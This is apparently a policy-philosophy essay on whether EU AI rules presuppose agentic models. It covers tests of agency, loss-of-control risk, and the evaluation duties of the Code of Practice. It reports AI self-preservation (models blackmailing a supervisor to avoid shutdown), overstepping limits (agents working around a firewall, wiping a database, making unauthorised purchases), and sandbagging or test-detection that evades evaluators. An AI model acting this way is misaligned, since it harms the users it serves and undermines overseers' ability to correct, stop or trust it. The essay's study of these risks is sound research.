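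In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor objected that purpose requires a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in 1950 with the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls were steering instead of a human being. A court trying a murder case would need to know which it was, but an engineer designing a barrier needs to know that the car will steer round obstacles, not what is steering it.

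### Dennett's intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to apply the laws of physics to its parts, and the second is to assume that it will work as designed. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this third method predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact inside it to discover about whether it has them.

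Almost anything can look like an agent if the method doesn't have to improve our predictions. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is and believes that keeping still is the best way to do so. This predicts nothing we didn't already know. A thermostat is only slightly better, because anyone who knows how it is wired can predict it without mentioning beliefs, and Dennett placed it at the bottom of a scale that has no sharp dividing line. With the guard dog, the method gives predictions that nobody could get from the dog's physiology. Likewise, "It will try another way of getting the package" predicts attempts by the coding agent that nobody has listed and that no engineer could work out by reading billions of weights.

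Of all the accounts, Dennett's helps the critic most. On the prediction reading of the critics' argument, regulators can treat a model as if it had goals without believing that it has any. Dennett would say that if regulators can't predict the model well in any other way, it has goals. But he gets this result by requiring less for something to have goals. A legislator who doubts that anything in a language model resembles human wanting could accept everything Dennett says about the coding agent and still have the same reasons to want the firewall to hold.

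### A causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to make Dennett's idea precise enough to test by experiment. They define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive, so it does meet the definition.

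Their simplest example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this, so the two chances swap. If the mouse starts to choose left, its choices depend on their consequences, and it passes the test.

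Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat by itself as an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on as the room got colder. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. They apply the same reasoning to machine learning. A training process adapts to the effects of actions, but the trained program generally does not, because its decision rule is fixed once training stops.

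The coding agent can still pass this test even though its weights no longer change, because a language model can take in new facts from its prompt, much as a person can learn them by being told. Suppose the company tells the coding agent that any change to the firewall will now disconnect the computer and make the installation impossible. If it changes the settings anyway, its use of this route was a fixed habit. If it drops the idea and looks for another route, it has passed the test, at least for this task. The guard dog would pass more slowly, by learning from experience which actions still bring it closer to the intruder.

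Using the test in law raises two problems. What counts as a decision depends on which variables the investigator includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, so two careful assessors could describe the same system differently and disagree about whether it contains an agent. The test also gives only a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises it on both counts and proposes a continuous measure, which is closer to Dennett's view that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. If that view is right, the question of whether a model is an agent may have no more definite an answer than whether a man is tall.

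### Beliefs, reasons and responsibility

More demanding accounts of agency also consider what produces the behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish three views in contemporary philosophy. On the intentional view, an agent acts because of beliefs and desires, as when someone reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes there is some in it. Supporters of the non-intentional view think an agent can act without a plan based on beliefs and desires, as when people jump up to dance on hearing music. The hierarchical view concerns a higher grade of agency. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can wonder why she eats under stress and resolve to stop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account of AI agents doesn't require humanlike mental states. They rate systems by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

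A thermostat has no beliefs or desires on any of the stricter versions of the intentional view. Most philosophers would probably grant the guard dog some, such as a belief about where the intruder went. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has any. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models satisfy the main theories of what it takes to represent the world internally, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), is more willing to grant agency to systems that learn from rewards, and thinks that those that use a model of their environment to look ahead may act for reasons.

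Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds are more sceptical in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They would describe a chatbot that says it wants to survive as playing a character who wants to survive. But they warn that this role play could do as much harm as a real wish to survive if the chatbot can send emails or spend money. Their position is a problem for the rationale reading of the critics' argument, because they doubt that the model wants anything, yet this doubt gives them no reason to relax the precautions.

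This work all predates the agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks with tools, so doubts about robust dispositions to act are probably weaker now. Evidence of such dispositions would still fall well short of showing that a system with aims is responsible for what it does. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tie moral responsibility to whether people act from a mechanism of their own that can recognise and respond to reasons, including moral ones. The guard dog can't do this, however clever it is. The coding agent can write an accurate paragraph on why employees should not tamper with firewalls, and may even act on it if someone asks first. Philosophers would disagree about whether it then recognises a reason or only produces text about one. Even if it does recognise reasons, nobody has worked out how to hold it to account, since it has no money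 to pay a fine and no reputation it cares about.

### Sorting the ten propensities

On these accounts, some of the Code's propensities may require only a disposition, others a goal-directed system, and others a responsible agent. The table lists the simplest kind of thing to which an assessor could correctly apply each term.

| Propensity in the Code | Least that it requires | Why |
|---|---|---|
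| Misalignment with human intent | Disposition | A car that pulls to the left departs from its driver's intent |
| Misalignment with human values | Disposition | An output can disregard someone's rights whatever produced it |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | Disposition, but a goal-directed system for deception that serves to evade oversight | A fixed fault can mislead people, while evasion has to adapt to the overseer |
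| "Hallucination", misinformation, obscured sources | Disposition | An assessor can count false statements |
| Discriminatory bias | Disposition | A fixed scoring formula can be biased |
| Unreliable performance | Disposition | A worn brake is unreliable |
| Lawlessness | Disposition | The assessor compares conduct with duties that a person would have |
| "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification, "power-seeking" | Goal-directed system | The behaviour has to return to the same outcome when circumstances change |
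| "Colluding" with other AI | Goal-directed system | Without adjustment to keep up a joint result, it would be coincidence |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI | Disposition | Two systems can get in each other's way without any aim |

Seven of the ten tendencies require only a disposition, two require a goal-directed system, and the tendency to use capabilities harmfully belongs to both groups. None requires a responsible agent. Lawlessness comes closest, because it involves comparing the model with a person. But a guard dog that kills a neighbour's chickens also acts without regard to the neighbour's property, and the Animals Act makes the dog's keeper pay for the chickens.

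### Objections to the sorting

Some of the entries are open to challenge. Mechanics use the word "misaligned" for car wheels, which have no aims, but many AI researchers use "misalignment" for something that could have had the right aims. A critic could argue that the word must suggest this here, since nobody calls a slipping hammer misaligned with the carpenter's intent.

A deeper objection is that the boundary between a disposition and a mental state is unclear. In *Dispositions*, Mumford (1998) describes a belief as a disposition to act suitably when the occasion arises, so that someone who believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella. If desires are dispositions too, then a defender of the rules can't dismiss a model's tendency as "only a disposition", because a person's greed is also a disposition. That point is fair, but it doesn't establish step 5, because even if every desire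 is a disposition, many dispositions, such as a glass's fragility, are not desires. The critic still has to show that the tendencies in the Code are like greed rather than fragility.

Others would say the table lists too many goals. An assessor could replace "power-seeking" with a pattern of behaviour, for example that in more than 1 percent of runs the model obtains access rights its task doesn't need. "Resistance to goal modification" could become a measure of how often the model keeps producing the old outcome after an operator has changed its instructions. Someone who rewrote the whole list this way could keep every duty in the Code while referring only to dispositions and not to goals.

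The rewriting works, so a provider could comply without any theory of machine goals, but it leaves out something true about the pattern of behaviour. Suppose the assessor of the coding agent lists every workaround in its logs (the other website, the private folder and the firewall settings) and the company blocks all three. The list gives no reason to expect a fourth. An assessor who describes the behaviour as directed at getting the package installed would expect one, and would probably advise the company to limit the agent's permissions instead of closing routes one by one. It therefore seems better to keep the two rows of the table that require a goal-directed system.

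The critic's best objection is that bias and unreliability, which need no goals, should hardly count, because the argument was always about loss of control. The Code lists deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the things from which a loss of control may emerge, and those are largely the items that need a goal-directed system. The Code also lists misalignment and self-replication, which do not, so step 5 is too sweeping even for loss of control. But part of the duty does concern dispositions that only a goal-directed system could have.

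If that is all "agent" means, step 6 follows for that part of the duty, but it establishes little. Navies have fitted torpedoes with devices that shut them down if they turn back towards the vessel that fired them. Such a device makes sense only for a weapon that steers itself, so whoever installs it assumes something about how the torpedo behaves. A legislator who wanted to repeal the corresponding part of the duty on models would have to deny that models ever change their approach to get round an obstacle, and people can check that claim against the logs.

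## The reply that the duties cover accidents and misuse

Defenders of the duties can concede that a few of the Code's propensities require a goal-directed system and still hold that the law deals with ordinary dangers. They can reply in three ways. The misuse reply is that the danger still lies in users, who will turn a capable model to bad ends. The accident reply is that losing control of a model is a malfunction, like a driver losing control of a car on ice. The neutrality reply is that a precaution can be worth taking whatever explains the behaviour it guards against.

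### Misuse and the four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 of the Code, in the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, lists four systemic risks that every signatory must consider. One is worded differently from the other three.

| Specified risk | Wording in the Code | Mentions malicious actors |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "enabling" attacks or accidents | Yes |
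| Cyber offence | "enabling" large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | "enabling" the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs | No |
| Loss of control | humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No |

A model usually enables an attack by helping someone else carry it out, so "enabling" roughly fits the misuse version of the reply, which locates the danger in the user. The fit is imperfect because the weapons entry also covers accidents, which would include a well-meaning laboratory following a model's bad advice on storing a pathogen, and the manipulation entry doesn't specify who is distorting people's beliefs. But the typical case is a fraudster or propagandist using a model, and his purpose makes the model dangerous.

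Loss of control is different because its definition mentions only what humans lose. It can be a kind of misuse, as when a malicious user tells a model to copy itself to rented servers and hide there from its provider. But the definition, like Recital 110 of the Act, also covers cases where no one intends harm.

At least one AI company makes the same distinction. In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the South Korean internet company NAVER sorts the harms that people fear from AI into "loss of control", where AI systems severely disempower the human species, and "misuse", where people deliberately use AI systems for dangerous purposes. The reply that the duties cover misuse therefore fits three of the Code's four risks, but not loss of control, the one that critics object to.

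It also makes it harder to explain why the duties should fall on the model's provider. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, because only the attacker knows how the email will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences downstream of the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. To guard against biological weapons, they would screen attempts to obtain what is needed to make them. They accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests deters casual attackers, but they think determined ones will always get round it. If they are right, a legislator who thinks the danger lies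 only in users has a reason to prefer other kinds of law.

A defender can answer that some misuse depends on things only the provider controls. For example, nobody downstream can stop a thief from copying a model's weights off the provider's servers. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act gives relatively little attention to the malicious misuse of agents, whereas the Code requires extensive misuse prevention and cybersecurity. Misuse explains many of the signatories' duties, but it doesn't explain why they must also consider whether they could still shut the model down if nobody was misusing it.

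### Loss of control as a malfunction

Authoritative scientific reports support the accident version. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by many governments, classifies loss of control as a malfunction risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does the same and lists it beside reliability problems.

"Malfunction" covers very different things here. The 2025 report distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive case, people stop meaningfully overseeing a system, perhaps because they have come to trust it or can no longer follow what it does. In the active case, the system behaves in ways that undermine oversight, for example by concealing what it is doing. Passive loss of control doesn't require the system to have a goal. A town council that approves every recommendation of a planning system without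 reading it has lost control of its planning, even though the system has only produced recommendations.

Some evidence supports the human side of this. The 2026 report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. In a clinical study also cited in the report, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of using it. A hospital in that position can still switch the system off, but doing without it has become harder. Neither study concerns anything as large as a systemic risk.

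The active case is harder for the accident version. If someone designed or instructed the system to undermine oversight, a possibility the 2025 report considers, the misuse version covers it. If nobody did, calling it a "malfunction" means only that nobody wanted it to happen. The word applies equally well to a monitoring program that crashes and an agent that works around its monitors. The critic can therefore accept the scientists' classification and still ask what kind of malfunction the law is meant to address.

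Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed answer in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI systems for dangerous behaviour such as deception. They consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, which can be of two kinds. In misalignment, a system's goals, and hence its behaviour, depart from what people intended. In a "pure malfunction", the system stops working as intended for some other reason. Their example is early GPT models, which gave bizarre answers to prompts containing certain rare strings of text. When asked about one such string, a model explained the word "distribute".

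Stix and colleagues think that even if researchers solved misalignment, pure malfunctions would still happen occasionally, and one could cause a catastrophe if people had already given a powerful system too much access. The accident version relies on this claim, which makes loss of control a danger even if no model ever has a misaligned goal. But their example gives the defender limited support, because a wrong definition of a word is much less serious than a disaster, and the argument depends on how much access people give to future systems.

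### How severe a loss of control must be

Stix and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "Deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained, though doing so is hard and expensive. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

They arrived at these degrees by reviewing 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI. They found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. They placed the line between Deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapting a threshold that the American government had used to identify national-level disasters. They admit that damage is a rough proxy for how hard an event is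 to stop. The small number of usable scenarios also suggests that this literature is still vague.

A coding agent wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Read literally, the Code's definition covers both cases, because the users couldn't "reliably direct" the agent. Stix and colleagues think it should not, since neither mishap came close to the scale of a systemic risk. Their reading is persuasive, and it means that defenders can't simply cite everyday mishaps with agents as the accidents that Article 55 is meant to prevent. They have to explain how such a mishap could become a disaster.

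The measures that Stix and colleagues recommend hardly depend on a model's motives. They observe that experts have not agreed which capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control, or at what level, so they leave both aside and concentrate on three things people can decide now: deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is what a system is for and where it runs. An army that uses a model to transcribe old documents runs much less risk than one that uses the same model to select targets. As for affordances and permissions, an assistant that only has to summarise a manager's inbox needs to read email but not send it, so the company can withhold permission to send. This limits the damage whether the assistant has a bug, misreads an instruction or is pursuing a goal of its own.

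The measures that Stix and colleagues propose do not depend on the motives of today's systems, but they depend somewhat on the motives of the future systems that Stix and colleagues fear most. They advise people to allow for future systems that might manipulate users into granting them more access. They also expect the approach to weaken over time, partly because companies and governments will want to give useful systems more freedom, and partly because a more advanced system might get round the limits by itself.

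### A loss of control that involves no goal

A mishap could grow without the machine having any goal, as in this invented case. A cloud company asks an AI agent to save money by deleting archives that nobody needs. An engineer tells it to treat an archive as unneeded if no one has opened it for 90 days. This specification is bad because people open backups only in an emergency. The company gives the agent administrator rights over every customer's storage because asking for approval each time would be slow.

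To finish sooner, the company runs 400 copies of the agent from one shared set of instructions. Each copy deletes 50 archives a minute, so the error now destroys 20,000 a minute, belonging to hospitals, ports and tax offices. A monitoring program raises the alarm after half an hour, when 600,000 archives are gone. The engineers try to use the emergency stop, but it requires a password file that nobody had opened for 90 days, and the agent has deleted it.

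For the next few hours, nobody can direct, modify or shut down the agent except by cutting the power to whole data centres. That meets the Code's definition of loss of control, and the damage could easily reach the scale that the Act requires. But nobody meant any harm, and the agent was not protecting itself. It deleted the password for the same reason it deleted the hospitals' backups. If one engineer had kept the password on paper, they could have stopped the agent at once.

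Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reach a similar picture by applying methods from other safety-critical industries. They model a coding agent at work inside a generic AI company, whose safeguards they reconstruct from public documents. Several of the hazards they find resemble those in the storage case:

- monitoring with a 30-minute delay may be too slow for an agent that acts quickly;
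- reviewers check each change to the code by itself, so a series of small changes can loosen the safety rules without anyone noticing;
- the documents identify someone who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that the gaps they find are in the public record, and that real companies may have filled them internally. More generally, they argue that a dangerous state can arise from how parts interact even when no part has failed. In the storage case, the agent followed its instructions, and the monitor raised the alarm and the emergency stop required a password, both as designed. "Malfunction" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the accident version describes, and "accident" is better because it includes harm from poor design.

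The critic can fairly reply that a simple script with a 90-day rule could have deleted the same archives, while Article 55 concerns only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On this view, the storage case is a real accident but a matter of ordinary software safety, and the law must have added its special duties for some other reason.

A defender can change the case slightly to meet the objection. No sensible company would let a crude script decide which of its customers' records matter, but it might trust a very capable model to decide. Suppose the model reads each archive and judges whether anyone will need it, and all 400 copies make the same subtle mistake. The company granted the wide permissions because the model was so capable, so the risk grows with capability, even though no goal is involved. The Code also lists features that can help make a risk systemic,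 such as speed, chain reactions and damage that people can't easily reverse, and the storage case has them all. This answer works for a large class of accidents, but it doesn't cover a highly capable model's ability to look for another way when someone blocks the first, which a script lacks.

Aviation authorities use the term "loss of control" when an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, without attributing aims to it. Stix and colleagues collected such uses from several industries and concluded that they transfer poorly to AI, partly because none of those industries has dealt with a system that might itself cause the loss of control.

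### A precaution that pays whatever the cause

The neutrality version tries to avoid the dispute about causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials put the yearly chance of a €10 billion accident with a general-purpose model at 2 percent, which makes the expected loss €200 million a year. If a duty to limit permissions and test emergency stops halved that chance, it would save an expected €100 million a year and cost providers €20 million a year. Officials can make this calculation without estimating the probability that machines have goals.

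The 2 percent is the obvious weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI because an insurer can price a car policy from past crashes and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing comparable, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Carlucci and colleagues similarly object that there is no agreed way to break loss of control down into steps, that no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and that tests of propensities are too immature to supply the numbers.

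Calculating the break-even chance of an accident helps a little. In the example, the duty's expected benefit equals its cost when the yearly chance of the accident is 0.4 percent, since half of that chance times €10 billion is €20 million. Officials then need only judge whether the chance is higher than that. But this is not much easier for anyone who thinks the chance could be anywhere between one in ten and one in a million.

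Besides such sums, the Code relies on the precautionary principle, which its seventh recital applies particularly to systemic risks where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may adopt useless or even harmful rules, while those who wait for better evidence may leave society exposed. Neither the principle nor the dilemma depends on what causes a model to do damage, so both fit the neutrality version.

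The first calculation hides a more serious problem with neutrality by assuming that the duty halves the risk whatever the cause. Suppose one official thinks that the whole 2 percent comes from plain errors like the one in the storage case. Her colleague thinks that half of it comes from systems that would work around their limits, and that the duty would prevent only a tenth of the accidents such systems cause. By his figures, the duty cuts the risk by 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 percentage points and saves €60 million a year. Both should vote for the duty, even though they disagree about the cause.

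Suppose someone proposes an additional duty, costing €30 million a year, to catch models that hide what they are doing. It has no effect on plain errors, but it halves what remains of the other risk, from 0.9 to 0.45 percentage points. The duty saves €45 million a year by his figures but nothing by hers, so she should vote against it. The neutrality version therefore works for general precautions but not for specialised ones. Still, the two officials disagree only about how models behave, and neither has to decide whether a model wants anything.

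### Sceptics about the control framing

Narayanan and Kapoor are among the best-known opponents of the idea that AI might escape human control and destroy us. They think AI is a technology like electricity, whose large effects will arrive slowly. They complain that both utopian and dystopian visions treat AI "akin to a separate species", a line that the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) highlights. They side with the critic in some ways.

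They treat most failures of control as accidents and recommend remedies that engineers already use. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong, and a circuit breaker halts it when it crosses a set limit. They would also make an agent's actions reversible where possible, which would have saved the hospitals in the storage case. This approach supports the accident version. But they classify an agent that escapes and copies itself, with catastrophic results, as misaligned. They define a misaligned system as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user, although nobody means harm and the system works as designed or commanded. The fault is that someone specified the objective incorrectly. Even this category does not require a model to have goals of its own.

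They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled that out. Their doubt rests partly on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. The break-ins of summer 2026 complicate that argument, because they happened during tests, when companies are supposed to find such faults safely.

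Their argument about legitimacy helps the critic most. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They write that many scholars opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 because its justification failed to convince anyone who did not share "the bill's unstated premises". This objection resembles the charge that the European rules tacitly treat models as agents, and it gives that charge some political force. If a duty did depend on a disputed theory of machine minds, people who reject the theory could fairly object to having to obey the duty.

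But their own remedy is close to the neutrality version. They want policies that stay useful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false. They list early warning systems, reports of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers among the measures that would help whatever the future of AI. The duty in Article 55 to report serious incidents would easily meet that standard. They would probably be less keen on the duty to assess a model's risks in advance, because they think people are poor at judging the risks of AI before they deploy it, and they generally prefer rules on use to rules on development. But that objection is about whether the assessments work, and it would apply equally if everyone agreed that models are mere tools.

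### Supporters who think the danger is a goal

Other people would reject the accident version because it leaves out what worries them most. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers have said about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one group of 14 chains, 12 speakers argue that very capable systems will pursue aims that don't match human welfare, and will acquire resources and preserve themselves as a means to those aims. They add that most possible aims leave no place for people, so such systems will end up displacing or killing us. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes a milder definition from earlier work, but even there, loss of control typically happens when a system "is given or develops a strong self-preservation goal".

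In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies to Narayanan and Kapoor and disputes their view that control is enough without alignment. It argues that fail-safes and permissions are no substitute for getting a system's goals right. The two officials had this same serious disagreement about which precautions will work.

Some legal scholars separate loss of control from the problem of misaligned goals. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI, allows that a system nobody can control might still serve human welfare. On this view, loss of control concerns people's power over a system and implies nothing about its goals. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) likewise separates whether humans could contain or deactivate a superior system from whether its goals would match ours. But its example of a control problem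 is a superintelligence that predicts and neutralises every attempt to limit it, which sounds very much like a system with an aim. These definitions of loss of control may not depend on a system's having goals, even though the scenarios people fear do.

Support from many people who fear hostile machine goals wouldn't show that the duties rest on that fear, though the critic could argue that it does. A parliament might pass a speed limit with the votes of some members who want fewer deaths and others who want less noise. If electric cars then made the roads quiet, the limit would still save lives, so there would be no reason to repeal it. Likewise, the duty to guard against loss of control can still be justified if models turn out to have no goals, because the storage accident would still be possible. But if the speed limit law also required quieter tyres, only the members who cared about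 noise could justify that part. The Code may contain a few provisions that only a fear of hostile machine goals could justify.

### Deception and resistance to change

The most likely candidates are the Code's entries on deception and resistance to goal modification. None of the three versions accounts for them fully.

The misuse version covers a fraudster who tells a model to lie, but not the glossary's own example of deception, in which a model detects an evaluation and performs below its ability, because that can happen without a user's involvement. The accident version can include this example, because nobody intended it, but then engineers can no longer tell from the word "accident" what to prepare for. In the storage case, they need a spare password so they can get back in and change the agent's instructions, which would end the deletions. If the agent resisted the change, it would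 keep deleting archives despite its new instructions, perhaps by another route, and a spare password would be of little use.

As for neutrality, a precaution against deception is a specialised one. A mechanic testing a car's brakes doesn't need it, because brakes work the same way whether or not they are being tested. Tests that account for possible deception are worth the extra effort only if some models behave differently when they are being tested.

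Narayanan and Kapoor offer defenders the best answer to this. They accept that researchers have already seen some deceptive behaviour in leading models, and they call it "a mere engineering problem" that developers should work on before and after release. An engineer can look for deceptive behaviour without believing that a model wants to deceive anyone, but she must believe that it might respond to her test by hiding what it would otherwise do. Her reason for believing this has to come from the models' behaviour, because the comparison with misuse and ordinary accidents doesn't provide one.

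## What tests of a model's tendencies assume and what they have found

The Code requires providers to test a model as though testing might change its behaviour. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the standard for the evaluations that a signatory must carry out before releasing a model. The results must be accurate within the test, reproducible by other people, and a good enough proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test.

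Testers can underrate a model by setting up the test badly. For example, a model may miss a flaw in a router's software only because nobody gave it a tool for reading the code. The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do and tends to do. Testers might allow it more computing time, improve the prompts, add tools or train it further. At a minimum, they must draw out as much as people who might misuse the model could, and match the set-up in which customers will probably use it. A model might also score badly because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The Code gives this as an example of model deception, and requires testers to "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations".

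The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these requirements with what eight developers report about their own tests. The reported practices include flexible limits on how much text a model may generate in hacking tests and, in weapons tests, "pass@5" scores, which count a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

A pass@5 score, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in five attempts, suits capabilities because an attacker may need only one success. A model that solves a problem in 30 percent of attempts would score about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). The score can mislead when applied to a propensity, which is about how often a model does something. A model that lies in 2 percent of conversations would score almost 10 percent. The Code's glossary blurs this difference by defining elicitation as work to "systematically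 enhance" both capabilities and propensities. Read literally, this encourages testers to strengthen a tendency and then report that they have found it, although the duty to match the expected set-up works against that.

The precaution against deception is the critic's strongest evidence that the Code treats models as agents. The glossary defines deception mainly by its effects, but Appendix 3 still has testers guard against deception by the model they are testing, and Appendix 1 lists the "ability to know if it is being evaluated" among a model's capabilities.

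### What clean runs can prove

Suppose a laboratory boils a kettle 3,000 times and the kettle switches itself off every time. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so the laboratory can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. For any large number n of runs without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

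The calculation assumes that the kettle works the same in a kitchen as on the test bench. If a model recognises 90 percent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 300 runs resemble real use, and the limit on its failure rate rises to 1 percent. If it recognises every test, the tests set no limit, because it could pass all 3,000 and still fail every time someone used it.

Testers of ordinary products also worry that the laboratory differs from the world. A battery that lasts ten hours in a warm room may last six on a ski slope, but the tester can cool the room. With a model, the important difference may be the signs that it is being tested, which are harder to eliminate than a difference in temperature.

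### Volkswagen's emissions software

The same arithmetic would have failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that recognised emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency alleged in September 2015 that the software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure, and that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed. The cars would have passed all of 3,000 laboratory tests, and the authorities would have learned nothing about their emissions in traffic.

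A regulator can have good reason to ask whether a product behaves differently under test without a theory of the product's mind. Volkswagen diesels such as the Passat emitted more on the road than in official tests, and nobody concluded that the cars were agents. The EU added emissions tests on public roads for much the same reason that Appendix 3 calls for tests that match a model's expected use.

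The critic can still point out that engineers wrote the car software to fool inspectors. EU law already prohibited "defeat devices", and its definition also presupposed an engineer: elements of design that sense things such as speed in order to weaken emission controls in normal driving. If no engineer made a model underperform in tests, the model seems to be the only thing left that could have had that purpose.

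But something can get past inspectors without anyone intending it to. In Asian rice fields, a weed called barnyard grass has come to resemble young rice, because for centuries farmers pulled up whatever looked like a weed and the plants they missed produced the next year's seed. Training could do something similar to a model. If a developer penalises bad behaviour but mostly catches it in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well in those situations and badly elsewhere, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone.

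The lack of a designer does make testing harder. Investigators who had Volkswagen's code could find out which signs of a test it responded to. Researchers can so far interpret only fragments of a model's weights, so evaluators depend heavily on its behaviour. Volkswagen's software also used a fixed set of signs, whereas a model might respond to signs that no tester thought of. If a model found a new way to pass whenever the testers changed the test, it would at least be a goal-directed system. Only experiments can settle whether models do that.

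### The blackmail scenario and its successors

Anthropic published the best-known of these experiments in June 2025, in a study of what it called agentic misalignment. In one scenario, described by the philosopher David Thorstad in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a Claude 4 model had access to invented emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 pm. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Other companies' models also resorted to blackmail, and the highest rate recorded was 96% (Nolan, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, 2025).

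That rate is weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, point out that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal, as Anthropic admits in its supplementary material.

The result is also out of date. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 percent of the time, but no Claude model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards has done so in this evaluation. However, the evaluation no longer measures what it once did. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, the first model in this run of perfect scores, it withheld the full results of its misalignment scenarios. It explained why in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduces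 the explanation. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative of real extreme situations.

Anthropic also warns that training a model on prompts very similar to those in the evaluation can greatly reduce blackmail in that evaluation but may not improve the model's behaviour in other situations.

Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as blaming the behaviour on "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". On that account, the model was continuing a kind of story common in its training data. This makes it less likely that the model had a settled wish to survive, though Shanahan and his co-authors' warning about role play would still apply.

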